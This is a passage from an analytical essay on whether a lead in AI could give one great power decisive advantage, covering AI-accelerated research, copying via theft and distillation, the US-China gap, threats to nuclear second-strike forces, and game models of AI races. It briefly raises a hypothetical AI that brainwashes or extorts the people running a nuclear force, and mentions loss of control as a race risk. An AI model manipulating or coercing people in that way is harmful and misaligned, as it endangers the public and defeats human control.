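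*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply late to adopt the same training method. The research group Epoch AI also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows none.

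If AI progress is exponential, a single doubling of its speed raises the ratio between a leader and a rival half a year behind from 1.65 to e, about 2.72, and the ratio then stays there. It keeps growing only if the speed-up keeps growing. Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

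OpenAI's data look even more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast.

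A factor of seven in loss does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Broader indices of capability show no such break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for this gap is that models differ in how well they use a longer output, the Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

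AI may not have caused the fall in loss. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw isn't certain of this but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It fits the timing well, and if it is right, the steep fall is mostly OpenAI catching up to where it should have been.

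Such disputes may become harder to settle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is a good guide to how much this should change anyone's views. He describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort even without more chips, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks that AI supplies much more labour than he had believed. A doubling of speed also rules out the view, which he has seen economists endorse, that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping much. It does not rule out a shortage that limits progress later, which he always found more plausible. Davidson therefore changed his mind strongly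 about when AI will automate AI research, but only moderately about whether an explosion would follow.

AI is probably speeding up research at one leading company, perhaps by a lot. There is little evidence that the speed-up reinforces itself. Ord explains that this may remain so because whether a process explodes depends on its whole future course, which cannot be known from a few months of measurements.

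### How a follower catches up

Rivals can keep a lead short by copying the leader, even if the leader's progress accelerates. The crudest method is theft, which Lifland and colleagues expect China to succeed at. Rendall and colleagues note that, on some accounts, espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

A stolen model is worth less to a country with few chips. As an illustration, suppose China steals a perfect copy of the best American model, but the United States has ten times as much computing power for AI research. The United States can then run ten times as many AI researchers. If λ is 0.7, as in the earlier example, American research will go about five times as fast as China's (10^0.7) from the day after the theft. China would have to keep stealing. It would do better to steal the method for building the model too, because that could also improve its own next model.

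Distillation is a less aggressive way for a follower to catch up, and it is harder to prevent. The follower trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic has several times traced distillation attacks to Chinese laboratories, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), although nobody outside those laboratories knows how much the attacks helped. A company can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it internal, but then it can't sell access to it.

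Anyone can download a model if its developer publishes the weights, and much of this copying now spreads models from China to other countries. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, warns that Washington has no control over Chinese models once their weights are public, and finds that these models are up to 17 times cheaper than American equivalents.

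The cost of training a model of a given ability falls even if rivals don't copy the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation required shrinks about threefold a year. At that rate, to use illustrative figures, an ability that cost $900 million in computing would cost $100 million two years later. A lead in any one ability is therefore temporary, unless the leader can use the time to stop others from catching up. But the leader's costs fall too, and it can spend the savings on developing a better model.

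Chips, skilled people and infrastructure are harder to copy than files. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A poorer laboratory can run fewer experiments, so it learns less about what to try next. Teams that have seen many large training runs fail hold much of this knowledge, and it spreads only when those people change jobs. A follower also needs data centres and the electricity to run them before it can deploy a copied model widely.

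### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the US-China gap vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Some give it as a percentage of performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the bigger problem with percentages is that many tests have a maximum score, so two models near it will look alike even if one is much more capable.

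A lead measured in months is easier to interpret, but it still depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* examines Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. On an index that gives heavy weight to everyday coding and agent tasks, American models had reached the same score only about a month and a half earlier. On Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for benchmark difficulty and is the better guide to general ability, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

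Both of these figures are backward-looking. For forecasting war, it is more useful to know how long China will take to match what the United States has now, and this forward-looking gap is longer. If recent trends continue, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, after about 8.6 months, and its rival Z.ai would do so after about 8.8. A single trend line for all leading Chinese models gives 11 months. If the leader is pulling away, the forward gap should exceed the backward one, as it does here. But these estimates extrapolate from few models and could easily be wrong by several months.

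Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind. The most recent figure is from late November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. The gap between public models therefore seems to be five to nine months. The true gap may be larger, since the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

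According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has never been shorter than four months or longer than 14. China has neither caught up nor fallen far behind in those three years, so a fixed time lag is a better assumption than its simplicity suggests. Even with a fixed lag, though, the US lead in capability may have grown unnoticed. If progress is now 1.4 times as fast as before, which is METR's figure with other companies' models included, seven months contain as much progress as almost ten months used to.

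### Inventing AI or using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that people who measure a lead in AI in months are measuring the wrong thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that power shifts towards countries that spread a general-purpose technology (one with many uses, such as electricity) through their whole economy, whether or not they invented it.

Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to American firms' wide adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which was possible because the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and much of the chip industry, and it seemed likely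 to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to the American lead in spreading computers to the rest of the economy.

The theory implies that a lead at the frontier of AI is worth less than it seems. As a crude illustration, suppose that American AI is 1.65 times as capable as Chinese AI, but that a fifth of the American economy uses AI well and two-fifths of the Chinese economy does. Multiplying capability by use gives 0.33 for the United States and 0.40 for China. Cheap open-weight models could help China gain an advantage through wider use. Ding himself has been sceptical of this, arguing that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

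Ding's theory draws on only three revolutions, whose effects on power took decades to appear. He also assumes that adoption needs many skilled people, but AI may supply some of that skill itself. An AI system that can rewrite a factory's software removes one of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity, though it cannot make managers trust the result. Ding did not set out to explain what a small, secret unit could do with one very capable system. His argument is persuasive about which country will be richer and stronger in 2050, but it is much less informative about a crisis in 2028.

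### What each kind of lead predicts

If a lead in AI compounds, the leader can be expected to gain a monopoly, and rivals to fear one well before it exists. In the accelerating case of the small model, the leader is only 2.25 times as capable as its rival after a year, and the rival might reasonably wait. Less than ten months later the ratio is above 12. A rival that waited for proof would have little time left to act, so it has a reason to act on suspicion, possibly by attacking. Rendall and colleagues expect the possibility of such a lead to be enough to bring an intense security dilemma and an arms race. A frightened government may act before it knows whether even a huge lead could overcome nuclear weapons.

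If AI advances are easy to copy, the great powers should stay near parity and the technology should spread widely to everyone else. Destroying the leader's data centres would achieve little if its methods were already in several countries, so the pressure for preventive attack should be weaker. Leaders would worry more about whoever gets the technology next, including small states and terrorist groups that are hard to deter. They would also have to assume that a rival could soon turn any new offensive tool against them, which favours spending on defence first. At least for public models, the measured gap fits this forecast better than a forecast of monopoly.

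If AI spreads slowly, power should shift gradually towards whichever country uses it best, and the shift might take ten or twenty years to show in the size of an economy or the quality of an army. Gradual shifts are not always peaceful, and Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth as a cause of war. Yet the United States overtook Britain without the two going to war over it, and a government losing ground by a percentage point or two a year has time to reform its schools, find allies or bargain.

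## Could advanced AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country that can still destroy a rival's cities can refuse that rival's most important demands, however far ahead the rival is in AI. Ann's forecast of a decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on AI defeating second-strike capability or making it irrelevant.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless without a powerful ally. Today North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has failed to stop its weapons programme despite having thousands more warheads. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear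 powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker, so any extra strength from AI would be worth less than it seems.

An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons before they can fire, shooting down those that survive, or cutting the links between the rival's leaders and their forces. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed all three methods in an interview published in March 2026 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They think deterrence will probably survive, but with serious downsides.

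### Finding every submarine and launcher

Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar hardly works through seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and finding patterns that human analysts miss. For this to threaten deterrence, every submarine would have to leave a detectable trace, and the attacker would need sensors almost everywhere, including in waters its rival patrols. It would then have to track all the submarines at once and destroy them at nearly the same moment. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could fail if even one escaped.

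Navies would also respond. They can jam sensors, or play recordings of submarines underwater to create false targets. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where their own forces protect them. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who has studied these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

The Cold War gives some support to both sides of this argument. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, which shows that a nuclear power can leave a serious weakness unfixed for years. Even then, the United States was never able to disarm the Soviet Union in a single strike.

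Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places, and AI is better suited to finding these. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search them quickly and shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude. This would require nearly continuous coverage deep inside enemy territory and AI that decoys could not fool. Many countermeasures are cheap. A country can hang nets over roads, build fake launchers or drive the real ones faster, all without advanced AI.

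Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is much less reassuring. He thinks AI and better sensors already make it possible to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which learn a family's driving habits well enough to detect whether a teenager is driving. The comparison probably makes tracking look too easy, because the driver agreed to carry the phone in return for a discount, while a submarine's crew tries to avoid detection.

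### AI can also help the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, expects AI to improve deception as well as detection. As Lalwani summarises his argument, a state could use AI to optimise its deceptions and so offset its rival's gains in surveillance. For example, it might design decoys to fool the kind of AI that will examine them. A state can also mislead its rival's AI long before a war. Winter-Levy points out that a state that expects others to watch its missile tests could alter them so that the rival's AI is trained on misleading data.

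Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's AI classifies 99% of each correctly. The attacker wastes weapons on about nine decoys, which is a tolerable loss. But on average it also mistakes one real launcher for a decoy, and that launcher can fire back. If the attacker also hits every doubtful target, it needs many more weapons, and the defender can raise that number by building more decoys.

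According to Fearon, Geist also makes the stronger argument that combining the sensor data for a perfect first strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a useful time, however good its AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. One reason for caution is that proofs of intractability usually concern the worst case. Simplified versions of protein folding are also intractable in the worst case, yet AI now predicts most protein structures well. Protein folding does not involve an adversary, however, whereas a government hiding its missiles will look for the cases its rival's AI finds hardest.

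### Shooting down what survives

With a good missile defence, an attacker's first strike would not have to destroy every enemy missile. No existing system could stop hundreds of missiles, but one that could stop five would be very useful to a country whose first strike had destroyed all but five. First-strike capability and missile defence are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

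A missile defence system has to track missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit every warhead in less than half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help to predict trajectories, recognise decoys and design lighter interceptors. But to remove the threat of retaliation, interceptors would have to become cheaper than the warheads and decoys they face, and the whole system would have to work the first time it was used in battle.

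The rival would also have to do nothing while another state built missile defences in plain view over several years. It could respond by buying more missiles, or missiles that change course unpredictably, or by finding another way to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia seems to have developed partly because it feared American missile defences.

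### Cutting the links to the forces

A country might keep all its missiles and still fail to retaliate if its leaders could not give the order. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI can do little to help an attacker disable some of them. A bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit, so knowing its location would not help an enemy much.

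Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command. The attacker would need access to many separate networks, some of which may not use digital technology at all, and would have to keep that access undetected until the day of the attack. The malware would have to work the first time, because a trial on the real network might look like the start of a war. Even then, the attack might only delay communications, so the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons before communications returned.

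Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out the leadership. These arrangements make an attack on the leadership less useful, but they put more trust in a few officers or in a machine.

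### Why Fearon expects retaliation to survive

Fearon intends his argument to cover everything from today's AI to superintelligence. He complains that some debates about AI resemble Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If debaters assume that AI can do anything physics allows, they have already assumed that every defence fails. He therefore looks for limits that would apply even to a very intelligent machine.

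Complexity is the limit he relies on most. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, involving sensors, missiles and people as well as software. Nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, and even a very detailed simulation can omit whatever would make the strike fail, so nobody can know whether an AI's estimate of success is accurate.

The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys or making choices at random. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in a private room, an AI can't predict the result, however intelligent it is, because it doesn't have the information. The defender can also isolate its command computers from outside networks, and use printed tables of random codes along with encryption. If that isn't enough, it could move its weapons to places an enemy can hardly reach. Fearon mentions the suggestion that missile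 submarines could operate in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

Some of these points are weaker than others. Random movement stops an enemy from predicting where a submarine will go, but it would not hide the submarine from sensors that could see through the ocean. Isolation can also fail, as it did when the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 even though their control systems were not connected to the internet. And parts of a first strike can be tested in peacetime. A navy can practise following submarines for years, and will often find out later whether it had the right one, but it cannot practise destroying all of them and every other target in the same hour.

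Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear force, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more effective, and that states would respond with costly and sometimes dangerous measures. But he thinks a planned attack would be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis between two frightened governments.

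### The case that deterrence will erode

Warnings about second-strike capability are older than modern AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they renewed the warning 17 years later. Geist has doubts about a perfect first strike, but he and his colleague Andrew Lohn warned in 2018 that AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040 even if technical progress was modest.

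*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument that AI could erode deterrence. Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but thinks the obstacle is cost rather than physics. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the lagging country still pays $1 million per missile, the leader can outbuild any arsenal. It could also afford huge numbers of satellites and underwater drones to look for submarines and launchers.

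Pimpale expects the cost of military hardware to fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his missile-defence example requires a hundredfold fall. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and cheap decoys would give the attacker the advantage again. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale thinks this is possible, since a satellite instrument that sells for more than $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

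Pimpale also draws on a 2017 study in which Lieber and Press found that modern missiles are far more accurate than those of the Cold War. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead and much less fallout. Pimpale estimates that a first strike might therefore kill tens of thousands of people instead of the millions a Cold War strike would have killed, and suggests that leaders might find this easier to contemplate. This accuracy does not depend on AI, so silos could become less safe even if AI progress stopped.

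OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) worry in *AI and International Security* that science could advance much faster than navies can replace their ships. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 the science would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers could have expected at the end of its service life.

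The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that few people have measured AI's effect on science. They suggest, for example, that AI could help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which might make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical, although nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when they wrote. The same science would presumably also improve decoys and make machinery quieter, and someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. But a navy can't easily rebuild a submarine that is already in service, so faster science could favour the side searching for submarines for a while, even if it advanced detection and concealment equally in the laboratory.

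Winter-Levy takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. He compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened country can adapt. If the advantage comes first, that country is vulnerable until it adapts. It would notice if a rival filled the ocean with sensors, but it might not notice if the United States improved its software for analysing intelligence it already collects. The most dangerous advance may therefore be the one that needs the least new hardware. Winter-Levy still expects testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow the attacker, even if the technology arrives suddenly.

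### Ten submarines

A simple calculation shows why confidence matters so much. Suppose, again for illustration, that a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, so that destroying one submarine doesn't change the chance of destroying another, the chance of destroying all ten is p^10.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten |
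|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 99% |

An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine will probably miss at least one. Even if that chance rises to 99 percent, the risk of retaliation is still about 10 percent.

The attacker also has to trust its estimate of p. Suppose its AI estimates p at 0.99, but the attacker thinks there is only a 50% chance that this is right. Suppose also that if the estimate is wrong, p is really 0.5, which makes the chance of destroying all ten about 0.1%. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 90.4% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 45%. Even a better weapon that made p exactly 1 whenever the AI was right would only raise the overall chance to about 50%.

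The attacker would gain more by resolving its doubt about whether a strike would work, but that is hard without tests. It would need about 300 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that its chance of success was at least 99%. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as certain. The president might not believe the report, and might not act even if he did. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

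These calculations assume that the submarines fail independently, which would be false if they shared a weakness. Suppose all ten have the same flaw, and the attacker's method of exploiting it has a 90% chance of working against all of them and otherwise works against none. Each submarine still has a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, as in the first row of the table, but the chance of losing all ten rises from 35% to 90%. Adding ten more submarines of the same kind would cut the attacker's chance of destroying the whole fleet to 12% if the outcomes were independent, but with the shared flaw it stays at 90%.

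Adding a different kind of force would help much more. Suppose the country also had mobile launchers that did not share the submarines' flaw. If the attacker had only a one-in-three chance of destroying all the launchers, the attacker's chance of complete success would fall from 90% to 30%. The attacker can have a shared weakness too. If one kind of decoy fools its AI in one place, it may fool it everywhere, and then all ten submarines would survive.

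Most academic theorists think an attacker would need to destroy the enemy's entire arsenal, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. US policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy considers how much damage a state would accept a political question, not a technical one. If leaders believe in damage limitation, AI could make a first strike more tempting in a crisis long before it could enable a strike that destroys every weapon.

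### Flaws that had always been there

A real case of AI finding a hidden, shared weakness became public on December 5, 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and shows who sent them. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, so good engineering could not have prevented them. The companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

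Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and does not have these flaws. Officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But adversaries already collect encrypted messages, and the NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency's advice has six steps, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography in use (R Street Institute, 2026, *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*). Presumably some operators do not know which of their systems depend on the old methods.

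An earlier sign of this ability came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system relied on HAWK, so the December discovery, which concerns cryptography that people already use, matters more.

For nuclear deterrence, the episode is a warning against trusting a system just because experts have failed to break it. It also fits Winter-Levy's concern about timing. The work went on inside two companies for months before the public heard of it. These companies knew about the problem before almost anyone else, yet they expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems. A country that learned of such a flaw from an attack would start moving its systems much later.

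But the announcement does not show that AI can penetrate nuclear command, forge its orders or silence it. It does not mention nuclear command, and there is no public evidence that any country's nuclear forces depend on the affected algorithms. The NSA's advice doesn't settle whether they do, because "national security systems" is a broad legal category that includes military command. Even a state that could break the encryption would need access to the messages, and reading an order is different from stopping it or sending a false one. The printed codes that Fearon recommends would also be safe from this kind of discovery, since no advance in mathematics can break a truly random code that its users keep secret and use only once.

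AI's success in cryptography is weak evidence that it would succeed in war. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. This makes cryptography unusually well suited to AI. A disarming strike is very hard to verify in advance, because the attacker gets one attempt and finds out only afterwards whether the AI was right.

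### What secure and doubtful forces predict

If second-strike forces stay secure, no lead in AI would let a country safely conquer a nuclear power or threaten its government's survival, though the leader might dominate world trade and win wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that losing the race would then be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the losers, who might catch up. A country that expects this has little reason to risk nuclear war to stop its rival's AI, but it may still risk war for other reasons. Fearon thinks AI could help one side seize marginal territory, and that nuclear powers could still stumble into war over something both care about intensely, such as Taiwan.

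If states come to doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack, they would probably act to protect them well before anyone can destroy them. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that confidence could start to erode as soon as a rival had AI that could reliably locate submarines. Fear of a strike that isn't possible could have a similar effect. Pimpale predicts larger arsenals, shorter decision times and more reliance on launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land.

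These responses differ in how well they work and in what they risk. Adding missiles helps if the attacker's chances of destroying each one are independent, but much less if the missiles share a flaw. It also gives the rival a reason to build more. Dispersing weapons protects against a wider range of surprises, especially if they are spread across different kinds of forces. But launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and crews that are hard to reach may need authority to fire without a direct order. Launching quickly would save missiles in silos that the enemy can certainly find, but it would leave leaders only minutes to discover that a warning is false. Using AI in warning and launch decisions adds further dangers. These responses could therefore preserve a country's ability to retaliate while making it more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

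The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. They have many possible reasons other than AI, so the upgrades are weak evidence that they fear it. A sudden interest in decoys, isolated networks or printed codes would be better evidence.

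For the next several years, nuclear forces seem more likely to remain secure than to become vulnerable, at least in countries with several kinds of well-hidden weapons. An attacker would need good sensors, good weapons and good reason to trust both, while the defender can often restore the attacker's doubt with cheap measures. This judgement depends partly on how fast military technology advances. Someone who expects a century's worth of progress in military science during the 2030s should have much less confidence in submarines designed before then, and should ask how quickly their owner would notice that they were no longer hidden.

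## When would great powers race, and when would they hold back?

If Ann is right about AI, the country that gets ahead may come to dominate its rival, so each government has a strong reason to race. Racing here means speeding up AI development mainly to beat the rival, even if that makes development less safe. If Ben is right, a government that holds back loses little, because it can copy the leader within a year or so. A small game shows when a government would switch from racing to holding back.

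### One game with three forms

Two states each choose to race or to hold. If both hold, each gets 3. If only one races, it gains V and the other loses V. If both race, each loses d. (All the payoffs are illustrative.)

V is the value of being ahead, and it depends mostly on how long a lead lasts. A lead is worth little if the rival can copy it within weeks, and a great deal if it lasts and overcomes nuclear forces. The damage from a shared race, d, includes wasted money, but the largest part is the risk that hurried developers cause an accident or lose control of their AI.

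A state's best reply is the choice that leaves it best off, given what its rival does. If the rival holds, the state gains V by racing and 3 by holding, so it should race when V is more than 3. If the rival races, the state loses d by racing and V by holding, so it should race when d is less than V.

| Values | If the rival holds | If the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10, d = 4 | Race (10 beats 3) | Race (−4 beats −10) | Prisoner's dilemma |
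| V = 2, d = 1 | Hold (3 beats 2) | Race (−1 beats −2) | Assurance game |
| V = 4, d = 6 | Race (4 beats 3) | Hold (−4 beats −6) | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get −4 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, has two stable outcomes: both states hold back, or both race. A state will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is 3q − 2(1 − q) and that of racing is 2q − (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is more than one half.

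In a game of chicken, each state wants to do the opposite of its rival. If a state convinces its rival that it will race no matter what, the rival backs down, and the state gets a payoff of 4 while the rival gets −4. This gives each state a reason to vow publicly that it will win. If both states make such vows and keep them, each gets −6.

The two sides may see different payoffs. Suppose Washington sees those of the prisoner's dilemma and Beijing sees those of the assurance game. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race too. One government's high estimate of V is therefore enough to make both race.

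Making a race safer can also make it more likely. In the game of chicken above, suppose safety research cuts d from 6 to 3. Each state now does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and lose 3, whereas before, one would probably have given way.

### Where the models began

Most formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The teams in its model choose only how careful to be and cannot hold back from racing, so the model is mainly about what determines d.

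Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI succeeds, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

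Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.5 (an illustrative value):

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less hostile teams take fewer risks, and in this model extra teams make the race more dangerous. A higher μ reduces the danger because it makes skill matter more relative to skimping on safety. Surprisingly, making capabilities public increases the danger. The leader then needs to take only enough risk to discourage the team in second place. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster, and only a leader ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions.

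The results depend on the assumption that the first AI decides everything. They also concern what teams know about a rival's ability, not its conduct. The teams in the model cannot agree on a safety level or check that others keep to it.

### RAND's two models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing whether to race. In this report from RAND, an American research organisation, each country develops AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first gains A, and the other adopts it later and gains B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both face a harm, c, from risks such as misuse, war or loss of control.

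A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain is

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in an assurance game, which the RAND report calls a coordination game.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. With a shared loss of 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With a shared loss of 30, each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Fast following also favors restraint. If the second country can copy most of the benefit, so that B is 70, the gain drops to 9, and even a shared loss of 10 is enough to make restraint stable.

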